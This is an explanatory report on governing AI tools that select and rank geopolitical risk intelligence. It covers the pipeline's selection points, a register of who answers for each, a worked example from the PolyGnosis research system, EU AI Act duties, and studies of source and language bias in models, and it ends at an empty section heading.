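# Governing AI tools that select geopolitical risk intelligence for analysts and leaders

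## What these tools do and where software chooses for the reader

Geopolitical risk intelligence is assessed information about political, military, economic and security events abroad that an organisation uses to make decisions. Companies, banks and governments have long employed people to read the news, official documents and messages from local offices, judge what matters to the organisation, and write it up for someone with little time. Vendors now sell tools in which AI does much of the reading and sorting. Such a tool collects far more than anyone could read, discards most of it, and ranks and summarises the rest for a dashboard or a leader's daily brief. Whoever governs the tool has to answer for both what it discards and what it shows.

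### The team and its readers

In 2025, as the United States threatened new tariffs, the drug maker Teva recognized that an important cancer medicine it manufactured in India was vulnerable, and built up stocks in the US before any duty could apply. News of the tariffs was public, so the useful part was connecting it to one medicine from one country while there was still time to ship it. The case comes from Evenett, Bedouet and Lang (2026), *Building Geopolitical Muscle*, a World Economic Forum white paper that draws on 56 interviews with senior executives of internationally exposed firms. More than half of those firms keep their geopolitical staff inside government or corporate affairs, and fewer than 20% have a dedicated unit.

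Most of the firms update their board of directors on geopolitical risk every quarter, while chief executives get short briefings, calls and texts. The insurer Allianz, for example, produces an update at least three times a year on the four or five most significant geopolitical risks. Somebody has to choose those risks, and people were doing so before any AI was involved.

Demand for help is clear. McKinsey's *How companies can strengthen their geopolitical risk readiness* reports a 2026 survey of more than 200 senior leaders. Fewer than a third called their company's geopolitical risk management mature, 28% rated it effective in supporting decisions, and only 15% reported a dedicated intelligence unit. The gaps they cited most often included early warning and intelligence gathering, which the vendors offer to supply. These are executives' ratings of their own firms, and McKinsey sells advice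 on such matters, as does the Boston Consulting Group, which helped produce the white paper. Still, two different samples give similarly low figures for dedicated units. A firm without such a unit is a natural customer for a ready-made brief, but is also poorly placed to notice what the brief leaves out.

It is harder to establish how many firms already rely on AI for this work. Evenett and colleagues found in January 2026 that its use for spotting geopolitical developments "remains limited", with most companies still sorting the news by hand or buying consultants' summaries. One company had trained a language model on its own method to collect material and produce board-ready documents, and Siemens was developing an AI "radar". Several of the products below arrived after the study's interviews, so these findings may already be out of date.

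### From source to screen

A well-run process begins with an intelligence requirement, a written question that decision-makers want answered. Analysts use it to judge what is relevant. A manufacturer might ask whether unrest in southern Peru could interrupt its copper supply in the next three months. The software vendor Silobreaker lets customers write their own requirements and link each one to the person who needs the answer and the business risk behind it. Customers can also choose from a library of more than 200 ready-made requirements, according to Silobreaker's *PIR guided workflows* (PIR stands for Priority Intelligence Requirements). The library saves effort, but customers who use it let the vendor's wording determine what counts as relevant.

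Seerist's *Verified Events and EventsAI*, a product page from another vendor of risk intelligence, lists a real item among its sample events, a march by miners through Juliaca, a city in southern Peru, to demand better safety. If that item began as a Spanish report on a local radio station's website, and the reader works for the copper buyer, quite a lot had to go right for it to reach the reader's screen.

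The tool first had to collect the radio station's report, which it could do only if the station's website was among its sources. According to the Joint Research Centre's *About EMM*, the European Commission's media monitoring system covers more than 20,000 websites and processes about 500,000 pages a day in 80 languages. But every source list has limits, which people set for ordinary reasons such as cost and convenience. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) assembled 415 intelligence reports to test AI question answering, using software set to collect only English publications and skip anything behind a hard paywall. Four of the 126 publishers on its list contributed nothing because the software could retrieve no English documents from them. These limits are sensible for a research collection, but in a commercial tool they would have excluded the radio station's report, and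 no later step could have recovered it.

Next, software translates the text and usually labels it in the same step, marking the people, places and organisations mentioned and assigning a topic. Small errors here affect what later searches find. The Spanish word *paro*, for example, can mean a strike or unemployment. If the software picks the wrong sense, it files a report of a strike under economics, and a query about unrest doesn't find it.

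The tool then removes duplicates. News agencies and local papers repeat one another, so twenty articles may describe one event. Seerist's DiscoverAI feature groups such reports so that the user need not read them all. But grouping can also merge reports of two marches linked to different mines if they happened in the same region in the same week, which removes the name of the second mine.

The remaining items go through a relevance filter. The software scores how closely each one matches the requirement and drops those that score below a cut-off. The tool's discard pile is everything it collected but did not show, and in most systems it is much larger than what the reader sees.

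Surviving items receive further scores. Seerist tags each event with its category, location, severity, sentiment, reliability, source and time. Vendors then rank the items by different criteria. DiscoverAI looks for events that are "the newest, biggest and rapidly accelerating", according to Seerist's launch announcement. Graphika, a firm that maps how stories and influence spread online, ranks by relevance, risk and momentum, along with criteria that the client defines, according to its *See the Digital World in Context*. A march that two local outlets covered starts far down any list that ranks by volume of coverage, even if it matters a great deal to one copper buyer. Because readers stop partway down a list, ranking an item low enough has the same effect as deleting it.

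Near the end, a model summarises many reports in a paragraph or a line. In *PolyGnosis 2.0* (2026), for example, a research system that reads prediction markets alongside news, one component has to sum up a whole theme in a single sentence of about 220 characters. The last step is alerting, in which the tool sends an email or a phone message if an item's score passes a set threshold. Otherwise, the item stays on the dashboard until somebody looks.

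A selection point is any step where the tool keeps, drops, ranks, merges or shortens information. Nearly every step the Juliaca report went through fits that definition. Translation is perhaps the exception, though it changes what the later steps keep.

### Models, agents and retrieval

Software could do versions of all this years ago with keyword lists and simple statistics. Now a large language model (a "model" from here on), an AI system trained on text, can read, rank, summarise and write text. A model can also run as an agent, which chooses its own next steps and uses tools such as search or a database to finish a task. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes how an agent works in open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available material. The agent plans a collection of several steps, picks its tools, looks at the results,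 revises its plan, and repeats until it has met the objective or hit a stopping condition.

An agentic workflow is a chain of steps in which one or more agents decide what to fetch, keep, combine or send on. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) describes a simple one with three phases. A search agent turns the research question into queries from different angles, ranks the sources by how close their meaning is to the question, and passes on a file listing the best candidates. A reading agent fetches those in full and records what it finds in a ledger of sources, evidence, claims and assumptions. A writing agent produces the report from the ledger. Sources that the search agent ranks too low therefore never reach the writing agent. Agents also differ from older software, which uses a keyword list that an engineer can print out, in that they make up their queries as they work and may well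 make up different ones the next day.

Many products also let the user ask questions directly. The software usually splits its documents into short passages, finds the few that best match the question, and has the model answer from those passages instead of from memory. This reduces invention, but it adds another point where the software selects a small part of the material. Solopova and colleagues split their reports into 55,353 passages, and the system they used to build their test gave the model eight per question.

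In their tests, a good keyword search placed at least one of the passages cited in the reference answer among the top ten results for 93% to 96% of questions. On average, it found 89% of the cited passages for factual questions but 78% for questions about risk. The reference answers cited fewer than two passages on average, so a question about a whole country's outlook, which may draw on dozens, is presumably harder still. Even when the researchers supplied the right passages, the best of the six models they tested gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions and 70% of risk questions. These error rates probably overstate how often today's best models make serious mistakes, because the six were open-weight models (anyone can download them) well behind the strongest on sale today, and "flawed" included minor faults. The retrieval figures don't depend on the answering model, so they probably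 carry over better to commercial tools, though vendors may use a different search.

In the same project, automated content filters on some commercial AI services blocked part of the material, since reports on war and atrocities can look like forbidden content. The researchers switched to a model on their own hardware because the blocking would have tilted the collection towards milder documents. Few users of a finished dashboard would know that a filter had blocked anything.

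### What vendors now sell

Vendors' own descriptions are good evidence of what is for sale. They are no evidence of how well it works.

In April 2026 Silobreaker (2026) announced Mimir, an agent inside its platform that retrieves evidence, deepens an analysis and turns the findings into dashboards and reports. A companion feature lets a customer's own AI assistants query Silobreaker's data, so an executive can get an answer without going through an analyst. The company promises full human oversight, but the customer decides how much of it to use. Silobreaker's *AI enabled analytics* offers reports as drafts for review or lets customers "automate dissemination where appropriate". The software also handles first-pass triage, which determines what an analyst reads.

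Crisis24, a security firm, aims at more senior readers. Its AiiA platform runs on Foundry, a data system from Palantir, and Crisis24's *The Intelligence Infrastructure Behind AiiA* describes agentic workflows that combine and prioritise a client's internal data and outside information. The main product is a daily brief for directors and top executives. In a June conference clip, Fortune's *CEOs are getting presidential-level intelligence reports thanks to AI* (2026), Crisis24's president, Sid Kosaraju, compares the brief to the President's Daily Brief, the digest that US intelligence agencies prepare for the White House. Crisis24's *AiiA President's Brief* promises a document that "surfaces only the developments relevant to your strategic priorities". A director who has just the brief cannot check whether everything it leaves out is irrelevant.

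On 29 September, Janes (2026) announced a link between its data and Seerist's software for government and defence analysts. Janes keeps detailed records of military units, equipment, bases and chains of command, and Seerist's software detects events around the world. An analyst can now go straight from an event in Seerist to the Janes record of the forces involved. Before, executives of both firms told Janes in November, analysts had to move between separate systems. The link surely saves time, but it may also mean that more inquiries start from an event the software picked out, and fewer from an analyst browsing military records with a question of their own.

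Graphika's Decision Agents leave less to the reader than a chatbot, which responds only when asked a question. According to Graphika's *Decision Agents for Decision Intelligence*, the agents monitor a topic continuously and report "meaningful change". A person still chooses the topic and can set some of the criteria, but the software applies them and judges whether a change is meaningful enough to report.

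### The report that never appears

Readers can catch a wrong statement on a dashboard more easily than a missing one. If the screen puts the miners' march in the wrong city, a colleague in Peru can object, or an analyst can check the source. But when the tool shows nothing about Juliaca, the reader can't tell whether nothing happened there or the tool dropped the radio station's report. The reader may learn of the omission later, when the copper fails to arrive.

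Human analysts and newspaper editors have also always left things out, and their readers could not see what was missing. But an executive could ask the analyst what else had come in that week and why it was left out of the brief. With a bought tool, the rejected items are on a vendor's servers, if anyone has kept them, and there may be thousands a day that no person ever read.

Some products do indicate when they lack information. Seerist's question-answering feature, AskAnna, draws only on a closed collection of analysts' reports, confirmed events and rated media. Seerist's *The AI Intelligence Concierge* shows it replying that it has insufficient data when the collection holds no answer. That is better than confidently making one up, but it reveals a gap only when someone asks a question, and the copper buyer who has never heard of the march has no reason to ask about Juliaca.

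Human review, as vendors usually describe it, does not close the gap either. At Seerist, software surfaces events from incoming material, and human analysts then validate the sources and confirm the details. This should make what appears on the screen more accurate, and readers will reasonably trust it more. But the company describes no similar review of the reports that the software passed over. Its analysts can reject a false report of a march in Juliaca, but the review it describes would not catch a real march that the software missed.

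## Listing every selection decision and naming who answers for it

An organisation can't supervise a decision that it doesn't know its software is making. Governing one of these tools therefore starts with a register that lists each selection point, how the tool makes the choice, and which person answers for it. Much of the work is dull because it consists of asking engineers or the vendor how a setting got its value, and sometimes nobody will know.

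### Building the register

The list starts with a diagram of the workflow, based on the prompts, settings and logs of the running system, because a sales presentation may leave out steps such as duplicate removal. Tracing a real item that reached the screen shows every place where the tool could have dropped it, and tracing one that didn't shows a place where the tool actually drops items.

For each selection point, the register records what is decided, on what criterion, and by which model, prompt or rule. It also records whether anyone can reverse the decision, who sees the result, and who owns the entry.

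Each entry has to state the criterion the software applies, such as "similarity score above 0.7 against the text of the copper requirement". A second person can check that criterion and argue for 0.6, which they couldn't do if the entry said only "relevance". Whether a decision is reversible depends on storage. If the vendor deletes rejected items after 30 days, a customer can recover one only within that time, and only if somebody knows to look. For discarded items, the entry under "who sees the result" is often "nobody". The owner should be a named person. The entry also needs the model's version and date, since a new model can change what a step keeps even if the prompt stays the same.

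The register can record which sources an agent may search, how many queries it may run, what makes it stop, and where it logs what it did. It cannot list the queries themselves in advance because they change. If a vendor refuses to explain a step, the entry should be marked "unknown" with the date of the request, and the customer can address the refusal in the contract.

### A worked example

*PolyGnosis 2.0* looks for gaps between the news and the betting on Polymarket, an online market where people trade on whether events will happen. Its designers built it for traders and published long excerpts from their prompts, so an outsider can fill in much of a register.

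The first step is a fixed program, with no AI, that watches Polymarket and raises an alert when a price moves sharply or someone makes an unusually large trade. Over five days in March 2026 the researchers collected 752 alerts. About 60% concerned the crisis in Iran, and seven on the first day came from betting on the Second Coming of Jesus. A miners' march in Juliaca would have raised an alert only if someone had opened a market on it and others had traded heavily. The agents work only on what this program passes to them, so a review limited to the AI components would miss the step that determines what the system looks at.

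A clustering agent then sorts the alerts into themes. Its prompt groups the fighting, negotiations and economic consequences of one conflict into a single theme, and a second prompt reduces each theme to one sentence. On the busiest day, 114 alerts about Iran would have shared one sentence. On its own, the agent split the alerts too finely, producing an average of 22.3 themes per run, compared with the 18 that professional traders had made. The researchers added another agent that could merge, split or rename themes, and the average fell to 17.0. Overall agreement with the traders improved, but the score for keeping unrelated alerts apart fell from 0.97 to 0.94. That drop may matter more than the overall improvement to a copper buyer who needs two mines kept apart.

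Next, a keywords agent turns each theme into search terms for GDELT, a large database of world news. It produces two to five pairs of actors and three to six names. A search by pair returns only event records that contain both actors. This excludes many irrelevant records, but also any record that names only one of the two, such as one that mentions the miners of Juliaca but not the mining company.

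The last agent receives the market data, the theme's summary and a set of media measurements, such as the number of articles and how negative they were. It labels the direction of the betting and of the coverage, judges whether the two agree, and scores the theme's importance from 1 to 10, where 1 or 2 means noise. High scores go to events that matter to financial markets, which suits traders. A company that copied the prompt would also adopt that criterion.

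Errors can also pass from one step to the next. A poor search term and a real absence of news both give a low article count. In many cases the last agent reported that market and media agreed when there was no coverage, or when its own labels pointed in opposite directions. A reader could therefore be told that the two agree when the search had failed. The researchers recommend a fixed rule that compares the labels, and that rule would need its own entry in the list.

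The table shows how a company that adopted the design might fill in its register. The entries on recovery, visibility and ownership are suggestions.

| Selection point | Decided by | Criterion | What can disappear | Can anyone recover it? | Who sees the loss | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed rule | Sharp price move or large trade | Events with no active market | Only from another source | Nobody | Head of intelligence |
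| Clustering | Model and prompt, with a reviewing agent | Same underlying event | Differences between merged alerts | Yes, if the alerts stay attached | Anyone who opens the theme | Regional analyst |
| Theme summary | Model and prompt | One sentence of about 220 characters | Most individual alerts | Yes, if the alerts stay attached | Anyone who opens the theme | Regional analyst |
| Keywords | Model and prompt | Two to five actor pairs, three to six names | Coverage that uses other names | Yes, by searching again | Nobody, unless the tool shows its queries | Regional analyst |
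| Retrieval | Database query | Match with the search terms | News outside GDELT, or results of a failed query | Partly | Nobody | Data engineer |
| Analysis and score | Model and prompt | Importance to financial markets | Low-scoring themes and disagreements | Yes, if the tool keeps them | Readers who scroll down | Head of intelligence |

The researchers tested the clustering and the analysis against traders' judgements, using alerts that the trigger had already raised. They didn't test what the trigger or the news search had missed. They used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, which are well behind today's best models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in the later steps, but it would make no difference to the trigger.

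### Checking the list for gaps

People who build a tool tend to list the steps they worked on. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) provides a checklist that can remind them of others. It sorts 1,593 records of failures into 65 types, with 397 records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. It also places nearly every failure on a grid of five stages (the model's training, interpreting the goal, planning, carrying out the plan, and writing the answer) and six capabilities (perception, learning, reasoning, taking action, self-regulation and interaction).

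Checking PolyGnosis against each stage reveals several things missing from the table. At the training stage, the models' knowledge ended in January 2025, fourteen months before the alerts, which could affect whether an agent recognises two alerts as one story. At the goal stage, the published design has no written intelligence requirement and uses the trigger in its place. At the self-regulation stage, the reviewing agent could revise the themes at most three times. Without web search it averaged 3.00 rounds, so in practice the limit determined when the grouping was accepted, and it should be listed in the table.

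Of the records that had a full location, 52% fall in the part of the grid where agents take action while carrying out a plan. Li and colleagues explain that a failed call to an outside service may mean that the agent made up a wrong instruction, that the service was down, or that the service sent back a garbled reply and the agent didn't check it. In PolyGnosis, any of these might appear as "no coverage". The register should therefore record what the reader sees when a source fails to respond, and the screen should distinguish "we found nothing" from "we couldn't look".

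The counts don't show how often each failure happens, because programmers report what they notice, and a crash is far easier to notice than a missing article. The taxonomy is more reliable as a checklist, since 68 of 69 failures from later papers fitted an existing type. But it lists only failures, and a cut-off that drops the Juliaca march may not count as one if it works as its designer intended. Tracing real items through the workflow is still the only way to find such cut-offs.

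### Grading the entries

A tool may have dozens of selection points, and nobody can watch all of them closely. Two questions help to sort them. If a step dropped the report that mattered most to the organisation this year, how much harm would that do, given the other ways the news might arrive? And would an ordinary reader notice the omission in time to act?

| | Readers would probably notice the loss | Readers would probably not notice |
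|---|---|---|
| Serious consequence | Regular sampling | Prior approval, plus regular sampling |
| Limited consequence | Logging only | Occasional sampling |

Prior approval here means that the owner signs off the rule, prompt or source list before it takes effect, and any later change to it. It can't mean approving each item. Sampling means that a person regularly checks some of the step's decisions, including rejections. Every step, whatever its grade, needs a log, because without one there is nothing to sample.

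Nobody appears to have tested a scheme like this on intelligence tools. The nearest support is legal advice about agents in general. In *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggests that companies require human approval when an agent makes certain types of decision, could cause irreversible harm, or needs to step outside its assigned scope. The firm was thinking of agents that act, for example by deleting a company's code. But a news report that a selection tool discards without saving may also be gone for good, even if dropping it looks harmless by comparison, and an agent that starts searching outside its approved sources has left its assigned scope. Mayer Brown also warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An owner with forty changes to approve each week will soon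 approve them all without checking them properly, which is a reason to keep the top grade small.

In the PolyGnosis design, the trigger belongs in the top grade. So does the keyword prompt, since readers can't see which searches the agent never ran. The owner would approve the prompt and its limits, and an analyst would check a sample of the daily queries. Clustering needs only sampling if readers can open a theme and see its alerts. The importance score also needs only sampling, as long as low-scoring themes stay on the list. If the designers hid everything that scored below 4, the score would need prior approval. No step in this design is a clear case for logging only. Many commercial tools do have such a step, which removes exact copies of a news agency's story but keeps links to them.

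Consequences are hard to judge beforehand. A march in Juliaca, for example, can look minor until it interrupts the copper supply. A step's grade should therefore depend on the most important requirement the step serves, however minor its typical item looks. The owner should review the grade after a serious miss.

### Who should own the relevance criteria

Most entries in the register have an obvious owner. The relevance criteria don't, and at least four groups have a claim to them.

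The intelligence team understands the questions and the countries. It would know, for example, that *paro* on a Peruvian radio site probably means a strike. But a team that relies on the tool to cut its reading has some reason to prefer a strict filter, so it shouldn't be the only judge of the filter's settings. Many companies also have no such team.

The risk function knows the company's exposures and is used to keeping registers. It may be given the job anyway, since Pielichata (2026), in *We're gonna need a bigger board*, reported in February that responsibility for geopolitical risk was shifting to enterprise risk teams, which oversee risk across a whole organisation. But the risk function prefers risks that fit existing categories, so a new kind of threat could be filtered out just because the risk report has no line for it.

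There is good reason for IT to maintain the register, since it controls the settings and can stop a change from going live, but that doesn't qualify it to decide what counts as relevant. In PolyGnosis, the second clustering agent raised the average time per run from 53 seconds to 219 and the cost from half a US cent to 2.6 cents. An engineer would notice those increases immediately and might reasonably switch the agent off. But someone who uses the themes should decide whether the company can accept coarser or finer ones.

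The board can say which losses would hurt most, and only it has the authority to settle disputes between departments such as purchasing and security. But it meets too rarely to adjust a filter, and its members see only the finished brief.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Users of a news dashboard do not have to follow the code, but the same division would work well for them. The intelligence team would own the selection criteria, the risk function would monitor and challenge them, internal audit would provide assurance, and the board would oversee all three. In a company without an intelligence team, the best owner is probably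 the person who would bear the loss, such as the head of copper purchasing, with help from the risk function. The owner needs time and access to the rejected items. The code also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Buyers and local managers need a simple way to report a missed event, whoever owns the selection criteria. They are often the first to learn that something happened, and once they report it, the owner can look up which step dropped it.

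### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the general AI law most likely to bind a company directly. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own name, and on deployers, which use them in their work. A vendor is usually a provider and its customer a deployer. A bank that builds a tool for its own use is normally both. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so much government intelligence work falls outside it.

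The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*). No entry on that list mentions country risk or reporting on world events, so an ordinary geopolitical dashboard is probably not high-risk.

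A selection tool could become high-risk under the EU AI Act if it started to assess individual people. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending, tools that border authorities use to assess the security risk a traveller poses, and tools that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. Software that only ranks events in Peru, for example, is outside the list. If the register flagged every step that scores or profiles named people, a lawyer could see which steps to check. The list also covers critical infrastructure, but only safety components. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the Commission's draft guidelines as excluding functions that merely inform, which would leave out a power company's news brief.

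Under those guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product may count as high-risk if its vendor advertises it as suitable for nearly anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service won't prevent that if the marketing promotes such uses. A customer who puts an ordinary tool to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that under the draft, systems made of several agents "must be assessed end-to-end", so arguing that each agent does something minor wouldn't help. The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

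The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for uses on the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because these tools are updated often, few vendors should count on staying exempt.

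Two lighter duties can already apply to an ordinary dashboard. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendment makes clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level. A training session on the register would be a sensible way for analysts to build some of that understanding. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as machine-made in a way software can detect, with some exceptions, such as help with standard editing. The deadline for tools on the market before 2 August 2026 was 2 December. A vendor whose product writes summaries should be able to explain how it complies or why it is exempt.

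### Guidance and voluntary standards

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers test them. This guidance isn't binding like a statute, but a bank that ignores it can expect questions from examiners. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, which fits a numerical country-risk score much better than a written summary. The guidance is much older than today's language models, so a bank should confirm which version its supervisor now applies and whether it covers generative AI and agents. Even if it doesn't, independent testing suits a relevance filter well.

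The remaining frameworks are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires companies to follow them. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A selection-point register belongs mainly under "map", and its named owners under "govern". NIST has also begun work on standards for agents. Singapore published a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to keep people accountable for it. The register does something similar by listing an agent's limits and naming an owner.

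ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. A vendor's certificate is worth having, but it covers the company's management processes, so a buyer still has to ask what the relevance filter drops. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal duties those standards cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a system that presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

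## How automated selection distorts what reaches the screen

A team with a register knows where its tool selects, but still has to find out whether the choices lean one way. A filter that drops one report in twenty at random will rarely lose a big story, because another report of the same event usually gets through. But a filter that tends to drop reports in Spanish could lose every report of the Juliaca march. Researchers have measured several such biases in language models, mostly in tests on shopping, web search and political news, but none of them tested a commercial risk platform. A team can use their results to decide what to look for, though the effects in its own tool may differ in size.

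### The outlet's name

Source preference is a model's tendency to favour an item because of who published it, with content held equal. It is hard to measure in a real search because good sources tend to carry good items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. A separate model, which couldn't see where the items came from, judged which of the user's requirements each one met. The study compared only items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

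All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains, and they largely agreed on which ones. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. Among the most common sites, the models typically chose items from a favoured site about 15 percentage points more often than from an average one, and items from an avoided site 18 points less often.

The preference could also outweigh quality. In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agents chose only one item from such a pair, they took the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. They took the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. For the copper buyer, the worse item might be a well-known outlet's article about unrest somewhere in Peru, and the better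 one a little-known outlet's article about unrest on the road to the mine.

Some of this could reflect real differences between the sites' listings that the requirements didn't capture, so Song and colleagues also swapped the source labels on pairs of items without changing the text. Depending on the model, the same product did 19 to 65 points better under a favoured shop's label than under an avoided shop's label. The effect was smaller for scholarly papers (9 to 21 points) and for hotels, where two or three models showed no clear effect.

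The researchers proposed and tested two explanations. The first is that models learn a shortcut in training. The researchers invented some shops and trained three small models on pairs of products in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models picked that shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases, up from about half. The second is that models fill gaps in the text with assumptions about the source. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, all five models tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. If news works the same way, a model will rely more on the outlet's reputation when it reads a short radio report that doesn't name the mine or count the marchers than when it reads a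 long agency story.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on news. The study asked 12 models to choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Some runs hid the outlets' names, some showed them, and some swapped them between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more strongly when they could see the names. The models chose a right-leaning article more readily when it carried a centrist or left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

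Those 12 models were small or are now old, but there is no sign so far that the problem goes away as models improve. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in the larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in the newer versions of two model families.

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are a problem, and note that they could help users find high-quality sources. Any competent analyst gives more weight to Reuters than to an anonymous blog, and a tool that treated the two alike would be worse. But an analyst can explain that judgement and make an exception, and a source's general reputation is a poor guide to how much it knows about a march in Juliaca. The local station may have a reporter in the street, and the news agency's story may be a rewrite of the station's.

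Neither study included anything like a Peruvian radio station, so how models would treat one has to be inferred from other results. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service to other outlets 80% of the time when it saw the service's name, but only 53% when it saw the service's X handle, which it apparently didn't recognise. Impostors can exploit the same weakness. If models treat other unknown names this way, they would rate the radio station about the same as an average outlet and prefer famous outlets to it, even though nothing had counted against it.

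A team can look for source preference by comparing each outlet's share of the items collected with its share of the items shown. If one agency supplies 5% of the items collected but 40% of those shown, some part of the selection process favours it. The cause may only be duplicate removal, which often keeps the agency's version of a story, so the next step is to run the relevance filter on the same items with the sources hidden. The web address needs to be hidden as well as the name, because the address alone accounted for most of the effect in most of the models that Song and colleagues tested. Asking the model which outlets it prefers can't replace this test, since its answers may not match its choices.

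If the filter behaves differently with the sources hidden, telling it to ignore them probably won't fix the problem. A better design has the filter rate relevance without seeing the source, then apply a written reliability score that the intelligence team can read and correct. The radio station can then have a low score for national politics and a high one for Juliaca.

### Local and non-English reporting

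The radio station's report is also in Spanish, and the copper requirement is probably in English. Language can count against a report during collection, during the search, and when a model chooses what to cite.

Some gaps in coverage arise when news is collected, before any model processes it. GDELT, the news database that *PolyGnosis 2.0* searches, is substantially biased towards English, according to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026). It systematically under-counts local-language reports of conflicts in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A company with a mine in Mozambique could therefore have an excellent model and still see little of what local papers print.

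Many tools now also search the live web. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three search engines with four web-searching language models, using questions about 1,901 events in nine countries. When people asked in the local language from inside the country, only 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

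For a copper buyer abroad who asks in English, by contrast, the effect on the domestic share varied by model. But across questions about one country, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than the search engines did. The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and a newer one might do better. That might not matter much, because in Peru the domestic share differed by more than 20 points between Google and the other search engines. The search service behind a tool, which few buyers would think to ask about, may affect Peruvian coverage more than the model does.

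The study also left out events with fewer than five mentions in GDELT. A march covered by only two local outlets would not have entered the sample, so these figures probably overstate how well the models perform on the events that are hardest for a risk team to find.

When a tool has documents in several languages, it also tends to favor the English ones. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models answering an English question prefer to cite English documents. The preference is stronger when the competing document is in a language with less training text, such as Bengali or Swahili, or appears in the middle of the material. The software that ranks passages before the model sees them may also favor English. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026), English documents came close to the maximum preference score, but these scores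 may overstate the effect because they had not yet been corrected for bias in the measure.

*Linguistic Nepotism* also reports that models favour documents in the language of the question. A simple remedy may be to write the copper requirement in both Spanish and English and run both versions. A tool that translates everything into English on arrival may avoid this preference, but it then depends on translating words like *paro* correctly.

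*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current events. For two weeks in February 2026, the study tested six commercial chatbots with multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Accuracy was between 89% and 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but 79% in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The chatbots therefore showed no general penalty for languages other than English. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service runs more local stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. Most of the gap seems to come from search. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

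The chatbots could read Hindi perfectly well, but when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they answered from English maritime sources that gave 10% to 12%, not from the BBC's Hindi article, which gave 7%. Across all six languages, over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. The outright failures mostly involved local details and little-known names. When a chatbot has answered from a different source, an analyst who checks the answer against its citation will find that the two agree, and may well not check any further.

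The choice of model can also change which sources a tool draws on. In the same study, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other five chatbots almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the BBC's efforts to keep AI companies from copying its site, which some companies respect more than others. An outlet can therefore be missing from a tool for legal reasons unrelated to its quality, and a vendor that changes model supplier may lose or gain outlets without noticing.

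To check for this distortion, the team can compare the languages of the items collected with those of the items shown for each country. It can also run a requirement in both English and the local language for a week and note which events appear only in the local-language results. If the Spanish version keeps finding marches in Peru that the English version missed, the language of the requirement is affecting what the team sees there. The team would have to repeat the test for each country that matters, as the Hindi result shows.

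### The order of the articles

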